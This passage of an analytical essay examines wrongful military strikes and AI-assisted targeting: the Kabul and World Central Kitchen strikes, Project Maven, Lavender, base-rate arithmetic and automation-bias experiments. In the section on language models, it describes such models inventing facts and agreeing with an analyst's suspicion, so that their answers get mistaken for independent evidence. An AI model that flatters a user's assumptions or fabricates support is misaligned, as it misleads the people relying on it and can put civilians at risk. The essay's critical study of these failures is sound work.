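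The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people and wrote a classified report. The one-page public summary, the U.S. Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" and finds no violation of law. Said told reporters that the analysts had not overlooked the bag. He thought the intelligence had probably been sound but was mistakenly tied to "that house and that car", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*.

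The arrival at the compound was the only sign that could have been strong evidence, but only if the military had the right compound. McKenzie still thought it was an ISIS-K site because militants launched rockets from it the next day. Just Security, citing later New York Times reporting, says the military still did not know where the real ISIS-K building was.

The rest of the day's observations added little, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the address was right and any given car calling there had a 1 in 20 chance of being the bomber's. Seeing a white Corolla, at the ratio of 5 worked out earlier, raises that to 21%. If the bag, the jugs, the loading and the many stops are each 1.2 times as common among bombers as among other drivers, together they raise it to 35%, even if they are independent. But if analysts are convinced that the jugs hold explosives, and treat the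 same sighting of them as 20 times as likely with a bomber, that sighting alone raises the probability from 21% to 84%.

Long surveillance made this worse. McKenzie said his staff tracked many other people that day but none as closely. A person watched for eight hours will do more ambiguous things than a person watched for one, so analysts can learn little from the number of suspicious acts unless they know how many an ordinary driver would produce in the same time.

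In Kabul, unlike Uruzgan, the analysts mostly missed the contrary evidence instead of arguing with it. They did not recognise the aid group's office. They saw Ahmadi drop off three passengers on the way home, which would have been odd if he were carrying explosives, but the strike went ahead. No one noticed a child who was visible in the video two minutes before the launch. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that Said called it an honest mistake. He later told the New York Times that two children were visible nine seconds before the launch. Just Security also cites reports that CIA analysts elsewhere had seen signs of children but could not tell the strike team in time.

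The same belief shaped the first assessment of the damage. The team saw a fireball larger than a Hellfire should make and took it as proof of a bomb in the car. Investigators later concluded that a propane tank behind the car most likely caught fire. According to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*, one witness heard about possible civilian deaths about 20 minutes after the strike, and within three hours analysts believed it had killed three children. The military defended the strike until 17 September, when it withdrew its account after journalists reconstructed Ahmadi's day.

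Said asked for a procedure to counter confirmation bias, such as assigning someone to argue the other side, along with better information sharing and better checks for civilians. He limited these changes to urgent strikes in self-defence, and McKenzie similarly argued that analysts would have time to study a target's pattern of life in planned strikes. Just Security doubted this, because the analysts in Kabul were using methods that American forces had refined over many years. More time alone does not prevent such errors. The hostages died after hundreds of hours of surveillance, and in Uruzgan three more hours of watching gave the crew more material to misread. The New York Times also repeatedly found confirmation bias when it reviewed the Pentagon's files on civilian deaths in other air strikes.

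### The World Central Kitchen convoy, 1 April 2024

World Central Kitchen is a charity that was delivering food in Gaza. Israeli drones killed seven of its team in four minutes: Zomi Frankcom, Jacob Flickinger, Damian Soból, Saifeddin Issam Ayad Abutaha, and the security guards John Chapman, James Kirby and James Henderson. Frankcom was Australian, and her government appointed Mark Binskin, a retired air chief marshal, to examine Israel's response. He had no investigative powers, but the Israeli army let him watch 90 minutes of unedited drone video, without sound. Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT) published his findings as *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel’s Response* (2024).

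The charity had agreed the mission with the army, down to the vehicles, the route and photographs of the staff. Either the annex containing the movement plan did not reach the brigade watching the road that night, or nobody there read it in full. The brigade did know that Hamas had been hijacking aid trucks.

As eight trucks headed for a warehouse, a locally hired guard on one of them fired into the air. The brigade's fire support officer, a major who directed the strikes, judged this consistent with a Hamas hijacking. At the warehouse, 15 to 20 people, two to four of them armed, moved around the charity's cars, and the major and the brigade's chief of staff classified the gunmen as Hamas. They asked for permission to strike the cars, but their superiors refused because the cars were too close to the aid trucks. The division commander ordered that there be no more strikes around aid convoys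 that night.

A drone operator then thought he saw one of the charity's drivers put a gun into a car. After studying the video the next morning, the army acknowledged that he was mistaken. The guards, including the gunmen, drove north, and a drone followed them for three minutes before the army stopped tracking them, while the charity's three cars drove west. Brigade staff decided that leaving the warehouse had made the three cars fair targets. A strike in that area needed the division commander's approval.

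The first missile hit one car at about 11:09 p.m., and two survivors ran to the second car. The next missile hit that car, and two survivors reached the third. The last missile killed everyone there. The army's rules required a new identification before each of the later strikes, but nobody made one. Binskin thought it likely that one person died in the first car, two in the second and four in the third.

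Gunfire from an aid truck is much stronger evidence of militancy than a Corolla or a dawn prayer. Armed guards were unusual on a convoy agreed with the army, and Binskin could not rule out that the contractor who supplied them had links to Hamas. But the gunfire was evidence against the man who fired. Once he had gone north, the only evidence against the people in the three cars was that they had stood near him and a mistaken sighting of a gun. The head of the Israeli investigation confirmed that the brigade had relied on drone video alone to identify the gunmen as Hamas.

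The drone operators did not have the evidence that could have saved the cars. They could not see the logos on the roofs at night. Army liaison officers, who knew the plan, tried to ask the charity about the gunmen. They reached its American headquarters, which got a text message from a worker in Gaza saying that the guards had "fake guns". The exchange seems to have continued after the first missile hit.

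Binskin named three main causes: armed guards who were not in the agreed plan, the failure to pass the plan down, and the lack of a live link between the army and the aid workers. He thought confirmation bias had probably made things worse. The Israeli investigators called the strikes a grave mistake and said the officers had not identified the armed men professionally. The army dismissed the major and the chief of staff from their posts and reprimanded three more senior officers. Israel and Australia agree on the basic sequence of events, but Israel's embassy responded to Binskin's report by accusing Australia of misrepresentations and omissions, according to SBS.

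### People made these mistakes

Drone crews, analysts and staff officers made all three identifications, and none of the inquiries blamed an algorithm. Whether software makes targeting better or worse depends on how it compares with people who make errors like these.

*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) draws on an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents that harmed civilians. In some, commanders had knowingly accepted civilian deaths, but the vast majority resulted from human error. Attackers either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for fighters, often because they tied intelligence to the wrong place or person, or saw hostile intent in ordinary behaviour. The paper proposes using AI to identify protected people and buildings and so catch human mistakes.

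The three inquiries show how human analysts fail, but they cannot be used to calculate a false positive rate, because officials investigate strikes that went wrong and nobody publishes the number of drivers whom analysts watched and correctly left alone.

There is even less evidence on software. SKYNET, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" each automated part of pattern-of-life analysis. In March 2026, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* described military AI as mostly designed to help identify unknown or moving targets, for which analysts most need it. No armed force appears to have published, in 2025 or 2026, test results for software that does this analysis. The NSA's leaked SKYNET table is still the most detailed public measurement.

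Testers could fairly test analysts and software by having both judge recorded drone video of people, mostly civilians, whose identities investigators later established. Half of the analysts would first receive a warning like the one in Kabul. The difference between the two groups' error rates would measure confirmation bias, and testers could compare the software's error rate with both.

Software might weigh evidence more consistently than a crew does. A program with fixed weights would give a jug the same score on a quiet day as three days after a bombing, and it could keep "child, 5:36 a.m." in the running total regardless of how the crew felt. That advantage disappears if the warning is one of the program's inputs, or if an officer lowers the threshold because an attack seems close.

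Mislabeled training examples are a harder problem. For 19 days the US military's official position was that Ahmadi's car had been a threat. A program trained on its records during that time would have learned that a man who drives a white Corolla, collects a laptop bag and loads jugs into the boot is a bomber. The military corrected the record after reporters with sources in Kabul retraced Ahmadi's day, and few strikes in remote districts get that scrutiny.

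## Project Maven: detecting objects and combining records

American drones in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it went unwatched, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by CSIS, a Washington research institute. In April 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to review the footage with software. Officials presented it as an intelligence tool. But Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book on the project, reports that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran it, and his backers meant from the outset to use it for targeting too.

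People now use the name "Maven" for two kinds of software. Computer-vision programs mark objects in drone and satellite imagery, and can mislabel a rock as a truck. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir took on after Google left the project in 2018, combines those marks with other intelligence, proposes targets and matches them with weapons. It can link a correct picture of a building to a wrong record of who uses it.

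Much of what the public knows about how well Maven detects objects and combines records comes from Katrina Manson's book, for which she did hundreds of interviews. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the book, raises the possibility that Manson's sources sometimes gave her a curated view, though they did tell her about many failures.

### Marking objects

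A computer-vision program runs a classifier over each video frame. When a patch scores above the threshold, the program marks it on the operator's screen with a label such as "vehicle" or "person". Training one such program might take 10,000 images with accurate labels, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of the book.

The early programs performed poorly. In Somalia in 2017 they labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan a year later they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. The marks they placed on objects also flickered. In an interview, Manson explained that the software judged every frame separately, so a mark disappeared whenever the program missed the object in a frame (Hendrix, 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*). If a program recognised a truck in 90% of frames, at 30 frames a second, the mark would disappear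 about three times a second. The special operators in Somalia soon disconnected the software.

Maven then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the display. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a coloured blob, which could hide a weapon on his shoulder. The analysts began to accept the software after a raid in which it marked someone hiding in bushes whom none of them had seen. In another case an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the path of a planned drone strike. When Maven's staff ran the software on the same video, it found him in less than a second.

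### From a yellow box to a strike

The Maven Smart System drew on 179 data feeds at US Central Command in 2024, and CSIS's industry contacts say the number has grown since. The feeds include drone and satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and documents. The system's map shows detected objects in yellow boxes. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the operator clicks on one, and the software lists nearby aircraft and other weapons, which he can compare by time to strike, distance and fuel. He picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

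This used to take eight or nine separate systems. Cukor said that analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of rigour, but its evidence is about speed and staffing, not whether the smaller team catches as many mistakes.

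Manson watched the system's developers at work in 2023 and 2024. They counted six points in the decision cycle where people had been involved. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at a fourth the person had become a supervisor. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

Merging feeds can improve precision, because a radar signal from the same spot as a vehicle in a photograph is a second, fairly independent test. But the software has to decide which signals belong to which object, usually by location, and it may match them wrongly if the location is wrong or out of date. The Kabul analysts probably made this kind of mistake by hand. A single map makes the mistake easier to spot if it displays the conflicting records side by side, but harder if it shows only a finished target with several sources attached. Old records cause similar trouble, as in the American strike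 on a school in Minab, Iran, which a later section examines.

### How often the mark is right

The published accuracy figures come from different places and years, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Setting | Reported figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% success rate | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% success rate | *Point, click, destroy* |
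| US tests, reported in 2024 | Maven identified about 60% of objects, human analysts 84% | Press reports |
| Ukraine, well into the war | Ten wrong detections per square kilometre | *Point, click, destroy* |

The Somalia figure is a precision of less than 50%. "Success rate" is as ambiguous as "90% accurate", since it could mean precision or the share of real objects that the program found. Journalists quote the comparison with analysts more than any other figure, but engineers have since retrained and replaced the programs, so a test from 2024 or earlier can't show how the current programs compare with analysts.

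The drop from 70% to 30% is more useful because it shows what happens when the surroundings change. In Afghanistan people stood out against dusty yellow ground, but in the Philippines they walked in front of thick green jungle. In Ukraine, snow and Russian tanks with their turrets blown off caused errors. At sea, spray on the lens could make a program lose track of a ship. An army fighting somewhere new may therefore have its worst detectors at the start of the war, when it may be striking most often. The Pentagon tries to avoid this by collecting images early, and one defence official told Manson that the United States was constantly watching China's armed forces for training data.

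A detector's scores may not show the operator that it is unreliable. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an Air Force target detector that was right only 25% of the time after its developers trained it on the wrong data, though its scores implied that it was right 90% of the time. The experiment was separate from Maven, but it matters here because raising the score threshold removes false positives only if the scores still correspond to accuracy as they did in testing.

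### Ten wrong marks per square kilometre

Calculating a false positive rate requires a count of non-targets, and an image has no natural count of "things that are not tanks". Counting wrong detections per square kilometre avoids this problem and lets an analyst estimate how many to expect in a given area.

A detector's precision depends on the base rate, which here is the density of targets on the ground. If a detector that makes ten false detections per square kilometre searches 100 square kilometres of countryside containing 50 military vehicles and finds 60% of them, the analyst gets 30 real vehicles and 1,000 wrong marks, a precision of 3%. If the same detector searches five square kilometres of road with a column of 300 vehicles on it, the analyst gets 180 real vehicles and 50 wrong marks, a precision of 78%.

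The same figure gives a rough false positive rate. A square kilometre contains 40,000 squares five metres across, each about the size of a vehicle, so ten wrong marks is a rate of 0.025%. That is well below the 0.18% that the NSA measured for SKYNET without its extra training examples. The detector rarely marks empty ground, but there is so much empty ground that even this low rate produces many wrong marks.

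Most wrong marks of this kind are easy to correct, because a person can usually see that a rock is not a truck. Mistaking a civilian truck for a military one is worse. In an invented example, a detector scans two areas of 20 square kilometres, one a near-empty stretch of front line in Ukraine and the other a populated town. In both, it finds 60% of military vehicles, wrongly labels 5% of civilian vehicles as military, and makes ten marks per square kilometre on things that are not vehicles.

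| | Front line | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 95 | 10 |
| Civilian vehicles | 5 | 4,990 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 57 | 6 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | fewer than 1 | about 250 |
| Rocks, trees and so on flagged | 200 | 200 |
| Precision of the raw list | 22% | 1% |
| Precision once an analyst removes the rocks | over 99% | 2% |

A quick look by an analyst turns a bad list into an excellent one at the front, but it hardly helps in the town, where 250 real civilian vehicles that look somewhat military remain on the list. To sort those, the analyst needs to know who is driving, which an overhead picture seldom shows.

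So a detector that works well on a front line may be useless for picking targets in a city, and figures from the front don't apply there. Even at the front, the table may understate the risk to civilians. Soldiers who know that 95 of every 100 vehicles are military may stop checking and fire at all of them, putting all five civilian vehicles at risk, such as ambulances or vans evacuating the last residents.

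American planners make a version of this argument about a war with China. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says people have told her that commercial ships would have had time to leave the area, so anything still there would be an enemy, and a detector that could only tell that something was there would be good enough. A shot that misses at sea also hits water, whereas in a city it might hit civilians. The argument depends on whether the civilian ships have left. A detector that reports only "something there" will not protect a fishing boat that never got the warning.

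### What happened in Ukraine

Maven got its first large test after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Its early algorithms didn't suit the terrain, so American officers had engineers at Microsoft and Amazon retrain them overnight, partly on pictures of the long line of tanks heading for Kyiv. The project also cut more than 1,500 algorithms down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. The 18th Airborne Corps then passed likely targets to the Ukrainians, calling them "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was choosing targets in the war. On some days it sent 70, and on the busiest day it sent 267.

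Those numbers are counts of the points the Americans sent. Calculating precision would require matching each point with what the Ukrainians found or hit there. The Kyiv Independent, summarising a New York Times report in 2024, described Maven's battlefield results as mixed.

Ukraine was also putting simple recognition software on its own drones. An unnamed source told CNN in April 2024 that some carried a computer loaded with satellite and terrain data, which let them follow a planned route when Russian jamming blocked satellite navigation. The source said they could strike to within metres. People chose the destination beforehand, so a drone could navigate accurately and still hit the wrong building if they had chosen wrongly. Software that recognises vehicles and steers towards them in the last seconds of flight can itself pick the wrong vehicle, so its false positive rate matters as much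 as Maven's.

### Barisha, October 2019

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided a compound near the Syrian village of Barisha to kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. About 300 metres away, three farm labourers were driving home from work at an olive press. One of them, Barakat, a 35-year-old father of five, later told NPR that they had bought coffee and pumpkin seeds on the way and were having fun.

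Most of the American cameras were pointed at the compound. Shabibi (2026) writes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters hit the car, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

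Shabibi (2026) points out, in the version of *Maven's dawn* published by the monitoring group Airwars, that Maven's part became public only when Manson's book came out in 2026. What is known about the detection therefore comes from Manson's reporting, and what is known about who was in the car comes from Barakat's testimony. Neither source explains what the commander was told about the car or how long he had to decide.

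If the account is right, Maven correctly marked a vehicle on the road. Anyone scoring its accuracy that night would have counted the car as a success, and a better one than usual, because people had missed it. The mistake was to treat a car near a raid as a threat, much as the soldiers in Uruzgan had treated three vehicles whose passengers stopped to pray.

A detector that misses fewer people will also find more civilians, which endangers them when soldiers are ready to fire at anything that approaches. The labourers might have got home if a worse detector had missed them.

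Maven's supporters make the opposite case about Kabul. One member of the team, quoted by Kraus, wrote that the ten people killed there in August 2021 would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed putting AI on drone cameras. The shepherd test gives this claim some support, since it suggests that a detector might well have marked the child who was visible two minutes before the launch. But a detector would have helped much less during the eight hours before that. The labels "car", "person" and "container" would all have been correct for what Zemari Ahmadi was doing, and the analysts' mistake was to take the containers for explosives.

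### Language models

A computer-vision program turns pictures into a list of objects and places. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, work on that list and on written intelligence. In November 2024 Palantir and Anthropic announced that they would put Anthropic's model, Claude, on classified networks, and Claude later powered the Smart System's language tools. Users could ask it about uploaded documents or build assistants that drew on military data. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that such models could take in thousands of detections, identify patterns across time, and help analysts interpret what an enemy intended, which is close to pattern-of-life analysis.

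Accounts of what Claude did in the 2026 war against Iran differ. The Decoder relays a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also relays a Guardian report that the system recommended weapons, taking account of stocks and past performance. The Brennan Center, a legal institute, adds that the Pentagon was reportedly using AI to judge whether attacks were legal. Defense One (2026) cautions that Claude was one part of the larger Maven system. In Manson's account, which is the most precise, language models were speeding up the steps that lead to a decision but were not finding targets through computer vision.

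These reports can all be true, because "the system suggested a target" might describe a detector marking a missile launcher in a new photograph, a search returning a building from an old database, or a language model picking a name out of intelligence reports. Journalists rarely specify which they mean, though investigators would look for a different fault in each case.

Manson notes that language models introduce errors of their own because they tend to invent facts and agree with the user. If an analyst already suspects a driver and asks whether his day fits that of a bomber, the model may give a fluent yes. This would reinforce the analyst's confirmation bias, and the next officer may mistake the answer for independent evidence.

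The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which obliged contractors to remove its products from their Pentagon work. Anthropic is challenging this in court. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying that all Maven work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers by September 2026. He said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either.

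Michael was talking about preference and speed, not whether the new models make fewer mistakes with target files. The military could not learn that from any checks it ran on Claude, so it would have to test each replacement on the same files.

### Iran and the size of the lists

Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war and about 13,000 in 38 days. The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

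An anonymous NGA official told Manson that the United States could hit fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven, that computer vision raised this to 1,000, and that language models raised it to 5,000. These figures come from a single source and describe what the military could do, while in Iran it averaged about 340 targets a day.

Software may not have set the pace. *Accelerating the ‘kill chain’* (2026), a sceptical review of Manson's book in The Spectator Australia, argues that the opening burst owed more to pre-war planning than to AI, and that the later tempo was about the same as against Iraq in 2003, when crew fatigue and supplies were also the limits. If so, the "fewer than 100" must refer to something narrower than a whole air campaign, perhaps targets that staff found and struck on the same day.

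The gap between 5,000 and 340 could make the lists safer, but only if commanders rank targets by how sure the analysts are. The Israeli officers who used Lavender said they lowered the threshold when names ran short. A commander whose software proposes fifteen times as many targets as his aircraft can attack could instead strike only those with the strongest evidence. The reports from Iran, however, describe software that ranks targets by importance, which would put a doubtful record of a senior commander's house above a certain sighting of a truck.

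## How much human review happens and what it catches

Israel and the United States both say that a person checks each target before an attack. In the second week of the war against Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of U.S. Central Command, said in a video that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," DefenseScoop reported. Neither government appears to have published how long the check takes or how many wrong targets it stops. The evidence consists of a few Israeli officers' recollections, some American staffing figures, and experiments, most of them with civilians.

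### Twenty seconds a name

The best-known figure for review time comes from B., the senior Israeli officer who described Lavender to Abraham. He said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect, got through dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human". He checked only that the target was a man. The army assumed that the armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list meant the program had probably made a mistake. B. said an officer could quickly tell the person's sex from their voice. If the target was a man and the estimate of civilian deaths was acceptable, the army could bomb his house.

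This check could catch the error when a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not when he had given it to another man, which B. described as the most common source of Lavender's mistakes. It also could not catch the error when the system flagged a male police officer or rescue worker because his calls resembled a fighter's.

Officers had checked more at first, but B. said they stopped once the program seemed to be right most of the time. Another source defended the short check, saying verifying a name was worth an officer's time only if the target was a senior commander. "In war, there is no time to incriminate every target," he said, using the army's word for building a case against someone.

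The arithmetic partly supports him. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes 206 hours, or little more than a day for 20 officers. At half an hour each, it takes 18,500 hours, or 116 eight-hour days for the same team. But 200 officers could finish in 12 days, so a thorough review was possible with a larger team. By B.'s own numbers, checking 50 names at 20 seconds each took 17 minutes, which suggests that time was not his main limit, though he may have had plenty of other work. The short check seems to reflect how little time the army thought a junior suspect was worth.

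In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say it is likely incorrect that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike, but they give no other figure for review time. Citing 2024 reporting, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. That explanation is compatible with brief reviews, since commanders who accept that one name in ten is wrong have little reason to require longer ones. The IDF says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and to weigh the military advantage against the expected civilian harm case by case, but only the army's own records could show how often analysts did so.

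### Twenty people and a thousand targets

American officials have said more about how many people work on targeting than about how long they spend on each target. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compared a 20-person targeting cell with the 2,000-person cell of 2003. She also reported that Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. Dividing the staff's time by the number of targets shows roughly how much attention each one could get.

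| Case | Time per target |
|---|---|
| 2,000 people, 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 48 hours |
| 20 people, 340 targets in 24 hours (the average pace in Iran) | 85 minutes |
| 20 people, 1,000 targets in 24 hours (the first day in Iran) | 29 minutes |
| 20 people, 1,000 decisions in one hour (the Army's goal) | 72 seconds |
| B.'s check of a junior suspect, as he remembered it | 20 seconds |

The first four rows assume that everyone works around the clock. If the 20 people worked 12-hour shifts, the 29 minutes would fall to 14. That time also has to cover the whole job. In the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises, as Probasco describes them, soldiers found possible targets, identified and located them, removed the unlawful ones, ranked the rest, assigned them to units and fired. If a second analyst checks the first one's work, the check comes out of the same 29 minutes. B.'s 20 seconds covers only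 the final approval of a name the program had already produced.

These are not estimates of what happened in Iran. Far more than 20 people worked on the strikes, since Maven had tens of thousands of users, but the Pentagon has not said how many of them reviewed targets. Many of the first day's targets came from files that analysts had prepared before the war, some probably over years, and may have had many hours of attention. But a careful review of a building in 2019 cannot catch a change in its use in 2022. In the case of the school in Minab, officials also reportedly ignored warnings.

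Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman quoted in a news report that Jewish World Review republished, said AI did the initial screening of data so that analysts could concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. Some such division is unavoidable. CSIS cites an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. But people then review only what the software shows them. They can reject a false positive, but they may never see a missile launcher, or a playground beside one, that the software missed. Psychologists call accepting a machine's wrong advice an error of commission, and overlooking something because the machine raised no alert an error of omission.

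In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, says armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. O'Connor also reports former officials' view that the software largely worked as designed, but the people behind it may have been unable to keep up. In his 2021 book, the commander of Israel's Unit 8200 had described the same limit as a problem to remove, calling people a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

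### What a reviewer adds to precision

A reviewer works like the second test described earlier, rejecting some of the wrong names on a list but also some of the right ones. The table shows the effect of three hypothetical reviewers on two lists. The first list comes from the worked example of a million adults, a thousand of them fighters, in which the tool flags 900 fighters and 9,990 others. The second is Lavender's list of 37,000 names, assuming the reported 90% accuracy is correct.

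| Wrong names he rejects | Right names he rejects | Precision, worked case | Right names left, Lavender | Wrong names left, Lavender | Precision, Lavender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 8% | 33,300 | 3,700 | 90% |
| 20% | 1% | 10% | 32,967 | 2,960 | 92% |
| 50% | 5% | 15% | 31,635 | 1,850 | 94% |
| 90% | 20% | 42% | 26,640 | 370 | 99% |

In the worked case, even the strictest reviewer leaves more civilians than fighters on the list. When a tool scans a population with very few targets, human review cannot make its list reliable unless the reviewer is far more accurate than the tool.

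On a list like Lavender's, the weakest reviewer hardly changes the precision but still takes 740 people off a list for bombing. The strictest one removes 3,330 wrong names, but also 6,660 real fighters. Commanders notice the loss of targets, because each rejection shortens the list they asked for, but they seldom notice the benefit of removing wrong names. If a reviewer approves a civilian, the army may never find out, particularly if, as the Israeli officers said, it has stopped checking whom its strikes on junior suspects killed.

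B.'s check would belong between the first and second rows. If 5% of the wrong names, or the phones linked to them, belonged to women, checking every target's sex would remove 185 people and raise precision from 90% to 90.5%.

The share of errors a reviewer catches depends on whether they have evidence the program did not use, and on whether they still use their own judgement after seeing the program's answer.

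### How readily people follow a machine

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked 135 people to play drone operators, after reminding them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures of places for two-thirds of a second each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to remember whether the symbol had been enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

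Participants' first answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their minds in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%, little better than chance. When it agreed, they kept their answer 98.8% of the time. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. Participants who thought the robot was intelligent followed it more often.

These figures imply that participants abandoned about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones when the robot objected, so they kept some sense of when they were right. The machine error that matters most for targeting is labeling a civilian as an enemy. Participants would have caught about 72% of these errors with their first answers, but about 34% after hearing the machine. The real figure after hearing the machine was probably somewhat higher than 34%, because participants were more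 reluctant to change from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round.

The experiment probably exaggerates the problem. Participants could not look at the evidence again and never learned how often the robot was wrong, whereas an analyst who has seen a tool fail half the time would stop relying on it. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not try to model real military procedures. Even so, analysts in war often don't learn whether they were right, and an officer who approves a name without opening the intelligence behind it is in much the same position as a participant trying to remember a symbol.

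Experience with AI seems to affect how far people follow its advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a target identification task, then showed them advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and let them reconsider. The countries were the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust the algorithm slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introductory course for officers could make automation bias worse.

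In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less likely to follow the algorithm's bad advice and less likely to reject its good advice. The result is encouraging, and the study is among the few direct tests of automation bias in people with military training. But the survey took about 12 minutes and no lives were at stake. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, for a tiny amount of course credit. The comparison group had also done the task at least two years earlier, and many people became familiar with AI in between, so timing as well as training may explain part of the difference.

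*Robots in the moral loop* (2025), another study with military participants, gave some of them ethical advice from a robot and others advice from a human, and relied on what they wrote about their decisions. Nobody advised by the robot mentioned following it blindly, and several doubted that a computer could understand morality. But few people would describe themselves as obeying blindly, so the participants' choices are better evidence than their explanations. Moral advice is also easier to resist than a statement of fact. An officer who would never let a program decide whether to risk civilian lives might still accept its identification of the man in the car as a militia commander.

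### The better the tool, the rarer the errors

Reviewers make more mistakes when a machine is steadily accurate than when its accuracy varies, according to a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite. The officers using Lavender followed this pattern if B. is right that they stopped checking its targets because the program was usually correct.

Rarity alone makes things easy to miss, and the rare item on a target list is the wrong name. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in Nature in 2005, people searched simulated luggage for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when one bag in a hundred did.

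A more accurate tool can still leave far fewer civilians on the list, even if reviewers miss a larger share of its errors. Suppose that reviewers of a 10,000-name list miss errors at the same rates as Wolfe's searchers. If half the names are wrong, they miss 7% of 5,000 errors, or 350. If only 1% are wrong, they miss 30% of 100 errors, or 30. The danger is that an army might test its reviewers on a list full of errors, assume that they still catch 93% when errors are rare, and lower the tool's threshold as a result.

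The Patriot crews of 2003 faced both problems, because real missiles were rare and the crews had learned to trust the software. On the night of 22 to 23 March, a Patriot's computer classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not respond to the Patriot's electronic request for identification, and the crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry (2004), the crew's training had focused on recognising threats in general and paid too little attention to spotting false alarms. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

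The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite error in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Suspicion of every output would therefore have done harm in the Gulf, although it would have helped in Kuwait.

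### When machine help reduces false alarms

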